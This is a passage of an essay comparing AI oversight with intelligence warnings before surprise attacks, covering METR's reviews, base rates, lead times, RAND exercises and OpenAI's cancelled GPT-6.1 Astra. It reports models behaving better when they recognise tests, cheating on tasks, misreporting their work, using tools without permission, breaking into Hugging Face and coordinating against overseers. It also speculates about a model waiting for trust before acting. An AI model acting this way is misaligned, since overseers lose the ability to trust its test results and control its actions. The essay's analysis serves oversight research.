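Companies in the four-company exercise could also withdraw silently, which could make serious findings look rarer than they are. Suppose one review in five uncovers something a company badly wants to hide, and half of the companies in that position drop out. Of every 100 reviews, ten would be missing, and only ten of the remaining 90 would contain a serious finding. Readers would see a rate of 11% when the true rate was 20%. There is no sign that any company dropped out in 2026, but under the terms METR had agreed to, the public might never have learned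 of it.

The published finding was unflattering to the participants, which counts against the idea that company approval removed the report's substance. However, METR acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good working relations with developers. It also said it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR described the pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability".

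METR accepts no payment for these reviews, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR carried out 12 of its 15 listed model evaluations in partnership with a developer. The other three were of Chinese models with public weights, which anyone can test without permission. An evaluator who loses a developer's goodwill can still examine that developer's released models, but not the ones it is using internally, which could give the earliest warning.

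When it published the 2025 review, METR also acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the process. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into its newer models. This is a serious limit, because reviews matter most when a company has something to hide. But to deceive METR, a company would have to give false answers to specific written questions and hope that no employee contradicted them, which is riskier than leaving an awkward fact out of a report nobody checks.

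### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gives developers' reasons for withholding some information about safety: some of it could help people misuse the models, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially valuable. The company's answer is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their reasoning and conclusions. It had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it did. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

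METR mostly accepted these reasons in the sabotage reviews. Details of how Anthropic trains its models would plausibly have helped competitors, and a company that expects its rivals to see everything it discloses will put less in writing for anyone.

Legal pressures may also make a report milder than its writers' own views, even if nobody lies. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, which is why Anthropic could review its text. Publishing a frank account of a model's dangers can expose a developer to lawsuits. A company selling shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose risks that matter to investors, but its lawyers will also want to word those disclosures carefully.

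On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White repeated the company's commercial reasons for the redactions but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious.

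In a reply of the same date and title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy of the report by December 11. He accepted the case against publishing it but argued that this did not rule out showing it privately to a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the worry that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is logically stronger than Anthropic's. Anthropic said it was concerned that rivals might learn from the details, but a confidential copy need not reach rivals. The company could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that a few members of parliament may be unable to judge technical evidence without expert help. Those points support strict conditions on access more than they support leaving METR as the only outside body that can check the findings, especially when the findings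 concern the pace of a technology that Anthropic itself wants to slow down.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a completely open company can mislead its overseers if its own test results are misleading. AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, noted more signs of this in the new model. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so a good result is less reassuring than it seems.

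Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that a model would do something dangerous in real use. A test catches nine in ten such models and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well four times in five. The test then catches only 18% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance from 10% to only about 8%. Overseers who don't know that the model can recognise the test will still believe the chance is about 1%.

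Repeating the test helps only if the model sometimes fails to recognise it. If it recognises every test of a certain type, a hundred passes are no better evidence than one. A bad result is still informative, because a model that misbehaves even when it could recognise the test has shown that it can misbehave.

Anthropic found no evidence of coherent dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in 2026 was that this result might be partly due to the model recognising artificial scenarios. METR had raised a similar objection about Opus 4 the year before, pointing out that a model might recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so Anthropic could not rule the problem out just by reading that reasoning. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, the model cheated on METR's own tasks more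 often than its predecessor had, although METR had not compared the two rigorously.

The effect is similar to that of the missing ultimatum in 1941. Overseers expect a warning sign before the danger, and its absence reassures them even though the danger could arrive without it. The cause may be quite different, since Hitler meant to deceive Stalin, whereas a model may behave better in tests simply because training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. Overseers can know that the test has lost some of its value without settling whether the model intends anything.

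METR's confidence in agreeing that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low therefore depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In its May review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR (2026) likewise relied on its own testing and on the lack of public reports since release that the model had automated any important field. Evidence from real use is harder for a model to distort by recognising a test, but it arrives only after release, and outsiders may never see it if a developer uses the model only internally.

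## Why warnings do not lead to action in time

Even an accurate report that reaches the right people may change nothing, because acting on it means spending money, delaying a product or alarming the public over something that will probably not happen. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) traces most major failures to this stage. Betts argued that leaders' psychology causes more of them than analysts' failure to detect the relevant facts, because leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He also thought it impossible to separate a failure of intelligence from a failure of policy, because analysis and decision influence each other, as they did in Moscow in 1941.

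### Remedies that cause new errors

Betts doubted that reorganising intelligence services would help much. The evidence is ambiguous, analysts are often ambivalent about it, and reforms tend to decay. Leaders also have too little time. When Betts was briefly a junior member of the National Security Council staff, which serves the American president, even he never had time to read every analysis relevant to his work.

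He also argues that correcting one kind of error often makes another more likely. A Senate committee criticised American officials for relying on the latest raw reports instead of finished assessments, a habit that contributed to the failure to foresee the 1974 crisis in Cyprus. Before the Yom Kippur War a year earlier, officials had made the opposite mistake by disregarding fresh warning signs that contradicted finished assessments. A rule to trust finished assessments more would have helped with Cyprus but made the 1973 failure even more likely.

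Some reformers want advocates of rival views to argue in front of the leader. Betts replied that if the advocates are equally skilled and well informed, the debate strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones. It also forces a leader who lacks expertise to choose between experts. A minister who read both METR's assessment of Anthropic and Tadepalli's case against superintelligence in 2027 would face this choice.

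### Eleven false alarms in twelve

Rare events give leaders another reason to distrust warnings. Take a disaster with a 1% chance of happening in any month, and an indicator that fires in 90% of the months when it is coming and in 10% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is genuine is:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3%

If preparing costs a fiftieth of the loss it would avert, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 2%. About eleven in twelve alarms will be false, but that still leaves a chance of about 8% that any given alarm is real, so an official should act on every one. Over ten years there would be about 13 alarms. Preparing for all of them would cost about a quarter as much as one disaster and would, on average, avert one disaster.

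But officials experience the alarms one at a time. The first eight, spread over about six years, have an even chance of all being false. An official who serves for four years has nearly a two in three chance of never seeing a genuine alarm. Safety staff who assessed a new AI model every week at the same odds would see ten years' worth of alarms in a little over two years.

Some loss of trust is reasonable. An official might start out thinking the indicator is equally likely to work as described or to be worthless. If it is worthless, the chance of disaster after an alarm is 1%. After eight false alarms, the official should be only 35% confident that the indicator works. Yet the next alarm would still imply a 3.6% chance of disaster, which is enough to justify preparing. That chance would fall below 2% only after 24 false alarms in a row.

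In Israel, one false alarm was enough to weaken later warnings. According to Betts, Elazar complained after the alert of May 1973 that he could no longer argue effectively with intelligence officers, and he failed to persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Before September 11, 2001, American officials received so many warnings of possible terrorist attacks that they became less sensitive to them.

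An official who dismisses every alarm builds an excellent record. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied predictions of war every year from 1903 to 1950 and supposedly said he was wrong only twice.

A good warning can also look like a false one. Avi Shlaim, a scholar of the 1973 war whom Betts cites, pointed out that an attacker may cancel an attack after losing the advantage of surprise. The analysts who predicted the attack then lose credibility, even though their warning helped prevent it.

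Making the indicator stricter could regain officials' trust but leave them worse off. Suppose it then fired in only 2% of quiet months, but in just 50% of the months when a disaster was coming. One alarm in five would be genuine, up from one in twelve, but half of all disasters would arrive without an alarm, up from a tenth. Over 100 months, acting on the stricter indicator would save the equivalent of 0.45 disasters after the cost of preparing, compared with 0.68 for the original.

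This depends on the precaution being cheap. If preparing cost a tenth of the loss, an 8.3% chance would not justify it, and an official would be right to wait for better evidence. But waiting is also risky when the threat is growing quickly.

### How early a response must start

AI models keep improving while overseers prepare a response. If preparation takes 12 months, a measure that doubles every seven months, close to METR's original estimate for time horizons, grows about 3.3-fold in that time. If it doubles every 3.5 months, close to the pace reported in November 2026, it grows about 11-fold.

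If the danger begins when the measure reaches 100, overseers must start preparing at the following levels:

| Response time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74 | 55 |
| 12 months | 30 | 9 |
| 24 months | 9 | Below 1 |

A smooth trend helps overseers only if they act on the forecast. If they wait until the measure reaches 100, they will be unprotected for the next 12 months, just as they would be after an unexpected jump to 100.

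Acting on the forecast means asking for money and restrictions while models still seem harmless. At a reading of 9, the dangerous level is more than three doublings away, and critics can reasonably say the trend may not last. If the trend stalls, the preparations will look like another false alarm.

The trend may also speed up. Overseers who expected a doubling every seven months would start preparing when the measure reached about 30. If it then began to double every 3.5 months, it would reach 100 after six months, with half of the preparation still to do, and about 330 by the time they finished.

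Overseers can also narrow the gap by delaying the event, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, or by preparing plans and equipment in advance so that they can respond faster. Governments often neglect such planning. Chorev and Predd (2025) observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest events those trends might produce.

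### The options officials lacked in RAND's exercises

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers. Mitre works at RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. That spring, RAND began testing similar situations in its Day After AGI exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

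RAND thinks the American government will probably respond to AGI in one crisis after another, rather than mainly through policies made in advance. The exercises are therefore meant to find out what the government would then wish it had prepared.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each run lasted two hours, required no preparation and had 11 to 14 participants. They played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefed them, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor asked them to recommend a response.

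In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have established that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They saw little chance of doing both. Some precautions made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

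Players in every run wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they doubted that the government could do this selectively, or at all. The government would need to know which systems were in use and have arrangements with the companies that built and ran them, some of which were abroad. Players also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, backups for essential services, a private channel to Beijing and a means of attacking the rogue agents. Proposed attacks ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed to coordinate any of this.

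A government could not build most of these things in the week between the two turns. Shutdown switches, for instance, might have to be built into machines before they are sold. If such preparations take a year or more, a government that begins them when the crisis starts will finish long after it needs them.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a second scenario, Two Moonshots, which gave players more warning. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

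Here the players disagreed about what the warning meant. They had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and their estimates of the time left to act depended on how they defined AGI. Having more time did not settle how to respond. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

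The exercises are better evidence of missing tools than of how a real government would behave. Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. RAND set out to identify missing capabilities, so it was likely to find some, and two hours of discussion can't show which of them would work. Robot Insurgency also begins after people have died, so it can't show whether officials would have acted on a forecast a year earlier.

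### A warning that OpenAI acted on

Organisations do sometimes act on a warning even when doing so hurts their own interests. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less consistently honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

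OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was better in other ways, such as being less lazy. But according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, she said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on honesty and staying within its authority. On September 1, OpenAI had called the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, its most aligned model yet, meaning the one that best did what people intended. Its successor was more capable but less reliable in these respects, and a chart of capabilities would not have shown that decline.

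OpenAI had acted on weaker evidence in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, so it expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the company's Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have lost more than three weeks of preparation.

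Nobody can observe what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done after release, so its cancellation could look unnecessary in hindsight, as in Shlaim's example of the cancelled attack. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose maker knows the brakes sometimes fail. Most people would not ask for an exact accident rate before keeping such a car off the road.

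### Why a government decision would be harder

OpenAI's decision was easier than most of the decisions players faced in RAND's exercises. The company owned the model and could withhold it almost immediately. It also had test results for a finished product, so it did not have to rely on a forecast. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not need a legislature or foreign government to agree. An advisory group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

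The cancellation was also a smaller loss for OpenAI than it might seem. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so customers already had a strong model, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious after the Hugging Face intrusion, since another incident would have been far more embarrassing than a missed release.

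Governments can also act before any harm occurs. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. But that request covered only one company and one product. To halt dangerous training across the industry, officials would have to rely on evidence that the companies control, settle disputes like those in Two Moonshots, and accept that Chinese developers might carry on. A false alarm would also do much more harm if it halted the whole industry than if it delayed one release. If a halt did a fifth as much harm as the disaster it might prevent, officials would need to think the disaster at least 20% likely before ordering the halt.

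A government can have more reason to act than a company does, because a company that releases a dangerous model may bear only part of the harm. If it would bear a tenth, a precaution that costs a fiftieth of the total loss costs a fifth of the company's share, so taking the precaution is in the company's interest only if the chance of disaster exceeds 20%. For society as a whole, the threshold is still 2%. An alarm with an 8.3% chance of being genuine would therefore justify action by the government but not, on self-interest alone, by the company. This is a good reason for independent oversight, which Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for while welcoming OpenAI's decision.

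Cancelling a release also does nothing about dangers that arise earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, developers should have to document the run's safety. Ideally, they would do so with safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and conceded that it would be hard to make the arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

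## Where the comparison with surprise attack fails

Surprise attack could be a poor guide to AI for any of three reasons. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it owned the model and had tested it, whereas no intelligence service has that kind of control over an enemy's army. A technology also has no general staff planning to surprise anyone. Finally, Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War are famous because warning failed, so they may not be typical.

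### Did surprise always succeed?

Azar Gat, a professor of national security at Tel Aviv University, argued in 2024 that every twentieth-century attempt to open a war by surprise succeeded. His paper for the Israeli research institute INSS, *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, lists 13 attempts, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He thinks bias, groupthink and difficult personalities can't explain this record, because the victims differed in all these respects and were still surprised every time.

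Gat rejects the suggestion that some failed attempts are unknown, arguing that historians know the century's wars too well to have missed any. He also considers the suggestion that attackers simply wait until the victim is unprepared, but still finds an unbroken run of successes astonishing.

The second reply is weak. Suppose governments prepare 26 surprise attacks, and in half of them the victim notices and mobilises, so the attacker calls it off. Gat's method would count 13 attacks and 13 successes, although warning had worked half the time. Egypt may have called off an attack in this way in May 1973. Thirteen cases is also a small sample. If surprise succeeded only 80% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of 13 successes in a row.

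Gat lists the Yom Kippur War as a complete success for surprise, but he doesn't conclude that warning is useless. Before the war, Israel increased its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, even though Aman expected no war. He believes the Golan would have fallen without those tanks and Marwan's last-minute message.

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes judging warnings by degree, based on how well analysts understood the threat, how well the warning was communicated and how receptive leaders were. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows why a single verdict of success or failure is too crude. American intelligence publicly named a date that was only two days early, but Ukraine's leaders still thought Moscow was bluffing.

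### Warnings that worked

In June 1942, six months after Pearl Harbor, the American navy was ready when the Japanese fleet came to Midway. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, codebreakers in Hawaii had worked out that Japan was planning a major attack on Midway, and American planes sank four Japanese carriers. Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, used the two battles to ask what good intelligence can achieve. The enemy and the victim were the same in both, so the comparison is a fair test of how much precise information helps. But Gat's definition excludes Midway because the two countries were already at war by June and nobody needed persuading that Japan might attack.

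Other pairs of cases have the same limit. *Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018) discusses a book by Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott that compares failures with later episodes in the same war. Four months after Barbarossa, Stalin believed reports that Japan would not attack Siberia, and moved troops from there to defend Moscow. Six days into the Yom Kippur War, Israel acted on a warning of a new Egyptian offensive. But in Korea in 1950, American leaders foresaw neither the North's invasion nor China's later intervention.

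Robert Jervis admitted in the same discussion that he had taught students to study successes alongside failures but had not done so himself. Nearly everyone in the field had made the same mistake. Even if officials ignored warnings before nine disasters in ten, that would explain little until someone checked how often they ignored warnings and no disaster followed.

Terrorism offers far more cases. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets. Other people stopped 128 of them before an attempt. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of the 89 domestic plots among those 128, while intercepted communications helped stop only 11. In one case, a shop employee copying a video to DVD saw men in it firing what looked like automatic rifles and called the police. The FBI placed two informants among the men, who were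 planning to attack the Fort Dix army base.

Dahl concluded that authorities mostly stop plots by finding out exactly what a particular group is planning, and rarely by piecing together scattered clues. He acknowledged studying only failed plots, so he couldn't tell whether informants were just as common in plots that succeeded. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson, 2017) included both kinds. Of 121 plots since 1993, authorities or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82%, and only 15 succeeded completely. Undercover officers had supplied fake weapons in some of the foiled plots, and a few of those plotters might never have got that far by themselves. People who acted alone, or probably alone, had at least some success 63% of the time, perhaps because they had no accomplices to inform on them.

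These figures are good evidence that warning doesn't always fail, but they mostly concern small, frequent threats, and the authorities learned from earlier ones. The Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* recounts that the agencies that missed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing stopped a plot against other New York landmarks a few months later. AI overseers may improve in the same way after minor incidents, but they would have no chance to do so if a danger were catastrophic the first time it appeared.

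The public record of AI incidents is also selective, because a test that staff halted in time would rarely make the news. The Hugging Face intrusion became famous because OpenAI failed to stop it. Grabo observed that successful warnings can go unnoticed even within a government.

### A technology does not choose its moment

An attacker has a strong reason to strike when the victim is least prepared, but progress in AI isn't timed to catch overseers unprepared. If overseers are unready one day in ten, a danger that arrives at random has a 10% chance of coming on one of those days, while an enemy who can watch them will wait for one. AI progress also has no leader who might change the plan, as Sadat did in 1972.

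Langan Riekhof and Lin draw a similar contrast in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution. Military surprises have historically had a perpetrator with a purpose, but a technology can cause great disruption without anyone intending it.

People who use the technology can still choose when to act. A criminal with Kimi K3's public weights can attack a company on a holiday weekend, when few of its security staff are working. A government can keep its best model secret until it is ready to use it. Developers also decide when to announce a model, how much to charge and whether to publish its weights, so outsiders could not have worked out the date of the Mythos announcement even from a perfect forecast of capabilities.

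Surprise doesn't require concealment either. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked American policymakers with a model called R1. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that most AI researchers were not shocked, because publications, patents and commercial activity had shown how China was progressing. Policymakers were surprised because officials had too little contact with those researchers, and because many observers wrongly assumed that Chinese developers needed the advanced chips that American export rules denied them. The developers had tailored their software to get more out of the chips they had.

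The objection to the comparison would fail completely for a model that had its own aims and understood its situation. Such a model could wait until people trusted it with more access, much as an attacking army waits for the defender to stand down. For now, this possibility is a reason to remember the lessons about deception in case they are needed, but not to assume that every improvement in AI hides an intent to deceive.

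### Testing the thing one fears

AI developers can test their models directly, a large advantage that American officers did not have against the Japanese fleet in 1941. Developers can copy a model, put it through the same situation thousands of times, read its written reasoning and switch it off.

Unlike analysts who forecast wars, AI developers can test the same system thousands of times. If a model behaves safely in 3,000 independent trials that resemble real use, its developer can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 uses. But a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 uses would still do so about 10,000 times in ten million. The trials are also less representative if the model can recognise tests.

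Close access also doesn't guarantee understanding. In *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, argues that Israel knew Hamas and Hezbollah almost uniquely well before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023. As evidence, Bar cites the later operation in which Israel used pagers to disable thousands of Hezbollah's members. Yet this knowledge produced no adequate warning of the attack. The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* warns that abundant data can create an "illusion of certainty". A developer with millions of test records could make the same mistake, particularly if it mostly checks them for behaviour it already expects.

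Access is also very unequal. A developer's safety staff can run a new test within hours, while a government may have to ask the developer for the result. Outside overseers are therefore closer than developers to the position of an intelligence service. Testing can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

### Known dangers and unimagined ones

In 1983, the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir distinguished two kinds of surprise. A situational surprise comes from a danger that people know about but do not expect at that time or in those circumstances. A fundamental surprise comes from something outside their understanding of the world, so they have to revise that understanding as well as their forecast.

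Bar restated the distinction in 2025 and used it to sort historical cases. He classes Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War as surprises from known threats. He counts the atomic bomb as a fundamental surprise to Japan's leaders, who knew of the idea but thought it infeasible. He also counts the Iranian revolution of 1979 as a fundamental surprise, because foreign intelligence services had paid little attention to the social and religious forces behind it.

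How a surprise is classified depends partly on who classifies it. Lanir thought the 1973 war began as a situational surprise for Israel and became a deeper one as Israelis realised how badly they had misunderstood their position. Bar says Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the Iranian revolution, while Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, says the Mossad warned its government a year ahead, which gave Israel time to stockpile oil. September 11 may have been a fundamental surprise to American agencies, but Israel had already held exercises in which hijackers used an airliner as a weapon.

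A smooth trend mainly helps people avoid situational surprise. They can plot progress only towards a danger they have thought of and found a way to measure. The trend may then help them estimate when the danger will arrive, though forecasters have often been wrong by years even on familiar tests. Nobody would have inferred from METR's or Epoch's graphs that OpenAI's agents would set up a message board. AI safety researchers had long discussed AI systems that cooperate against their overseers, so at most the timing surprised them. For staff used to ordinary security faults, it was closer to a fundamental surprise.

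Recovery also takes longer when the danger is unfamiliar. After October 7, Israel could quickly use what it knew about Hamas, but it had only sketchy intelligence on the Houthis in Yemen and needed much longer to deal with them. Bar thinks extra money can shorten such delays only slightly, because an intelligence service must first learn an unfamiliar language and society. AI overseers who had to build expertise on a danger they had never considered would face a similar delay, while the models kept improving.

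### Pandemics, banking crises and new technologies

Barnea uses the term "diffuse surprise" for events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, where there were many signs but nobody recognised that they pointed to an imminent upheaval. AI progress is more like this than like Pearl Harbor, because nobody has written a master plan for it that a spy could steal.

Langan Riekhof and Lin classify surprise in more detail. They list four traditional types (attacks, new weapons, new uses of old weapons, and behaviour that contradicts expectations) and add six that can arise during the life of a technology. The AI examples in this table are one way of applying their scheme.

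| Type of technological surprise | Historical example | Possible AI example | Would a capability trend have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A revolutionary discovery | Penicillin | Models trained to reason before answering | Only after the line had bent |
| Unexpected timing | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949 | The MATH scores of 2022 | Yes, if forecasters had used the right slope |
| A new use | Hobby drones as weapons in Ukraine | Chain-of-thought prompting | Very little |
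| Rapid spread | Smartphones | ChatGPT | Very little |
| Delayed side effects | Asbestos | Too early to know | No |
| Several developments reinforcing each other | Personal computers and the internet | AI that speeds up AI research | Partly, as the line steepened |

Only the second row is mainly about dates. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect unplanned uses and long-term effects to be a greater risk than failure to forecast a particular advance. This suggests that overseers who concentrate on capability curves are watching for one of the more manageable surprises.

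Pandemics resemble AI progress in other ways. A virus doesn't plan an attack, and scientists can study it in a laboratory. Infections can also grow exponentially while case numbers still look small, so governments have to respond early for the same reason that AI overseers do. *Ascertaining a Strategic Surprise* (Inboden, 2017) counts pandemics as strategic surprises and notes that such events are often hard to recognise when they begin.

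Before COVID-19, governments had received many warnings of a pandemic. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the lack of preparation to leaders' preoccupation with current events. Encyclopedia Geopolitica's *The Geopolitical Reading List* (2026) calls such visible threats "gray rhinos" and asks why they still surprise governments and companies. The comparison with AI is weaker on motives, since companies can earn billions from faster AI progress and nobody has a similar incentive to spread a virus. An epidemic also slows when it runs out of people to infect, while nobody knows where AI progress will level off.

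Financial crises resemble AI development in some ways that surprise attacks don't. Before 2008, mortgage lending and house prices rose for years in published statistics, and banks made money as long as the boom continued. Supervisors relied heavily on the banks' own models of risk. When Lehman Brothers failed that September, credit markets seized up within days, partly because every lender feared what the others would do. AI developers also face pressure to keep up with competitors, and they supply much of the evidence about their own risks. But a central bank can lend money to stop a panic, whereas no authority can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them.

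### What overseers can still learn from surprise attack

The historical cases are biased towards famous failures, so they can't show how often AI warnings will fail. They do show that good information is not enough, and one such case refutes the claim that a visible trend guarantees safety. More encouragingly, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (Dahl, 2013) compared failures with successes and found that warnings worked when precise intelligence reached leaders who were willing to act on it. OpenAI had both precise intelligence and willing leaders when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

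Technology has no intent, so Germany's false ultimatum is a poor model for most AI progress. The comparison still applies to hostile governments, criminals and any model that learns to mislead its testers. A governing assumption and poor communication are dangerous even without an enemy, as DeepSeek's release showed.

Developers have access to their models, so they avoid much of the difficulty that American analysts had in finding Japan's carriers. That access does less to help people share what they find or interpret it correctly. Governments without access still have difficulty collecting the information.

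Lanir's distinction makes Grabo's habit of recording odd events more valuable, since a strange incident may be the only early sign of a danger that nobody is tracking. Gat's advice to keep enough defences in place to prevent a total catastrophe if no warning comes also applies to both kinds of surprise. For AI, these defences might include backups for essential services and tested ways to shut systems down, which would help even if overseers had misjudged both what the danger was and when it would arrive.

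## What reforms after intelligence failures achieved, and their AI counterparts

Governments often reorganise their intelligence services after a surprise. Israel did this more thoroughly than most after the Yom Kippur War, but Hamas still surprised it fifty years later, on October 7, 2023.

### Organised dissent in Israel

The Agranat Commission wanted the government to stop relying on Aman's judgment alone. The Foreign Ministry and the Mossad developed their own research departments, and Aman set up a small unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit is nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary". Yosef Kuperwasser (2007), a former head of Aman's research division, explained in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that the unit's papers go directly to the head of Aman and other senior decision makers, so no superior can block them as Siman-Tov's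 superior blocked his in 1973.

Experiments give mixed support for assigning someone to argue against a proposal. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) found that groups of business students made better recommendations when some members had to attack the proposal than when everyone sought agreement. But *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that someone who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone playing the part. People who heard the role-player tended to come up with more arguments for what they already believed.

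Officials can also reasonably discount a warning from someone whose job is to disagree. Suppose the chance of an attack is 5%, and a unit with that job sends an alarming paper before 90% of attacks but also in 60% of quiet periods. A paper raises the chance only to about 7%. Now suppose an officer who seldom dissents protests before 40% of attacks and in 4% of quiet periods. A protest from that officer raises the chance from 5% to 34%.

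### October 7, 2023

Thousands of attackers crossed from Gaza that morning, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel had known of a plan for years. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, heard of one as early as 2018 but did not consider it realistic. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, later obtained a plan known as "Jericho Wall" and described it in a 2022 report. That July, the head of the army's Operations Division, Yaron Finkelman, ordered preparations based on it, but Ynet reports that none followed. Shlomi Binder held the same post when Hamas attacked, and Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that nobody had ever briefed him on the plan.

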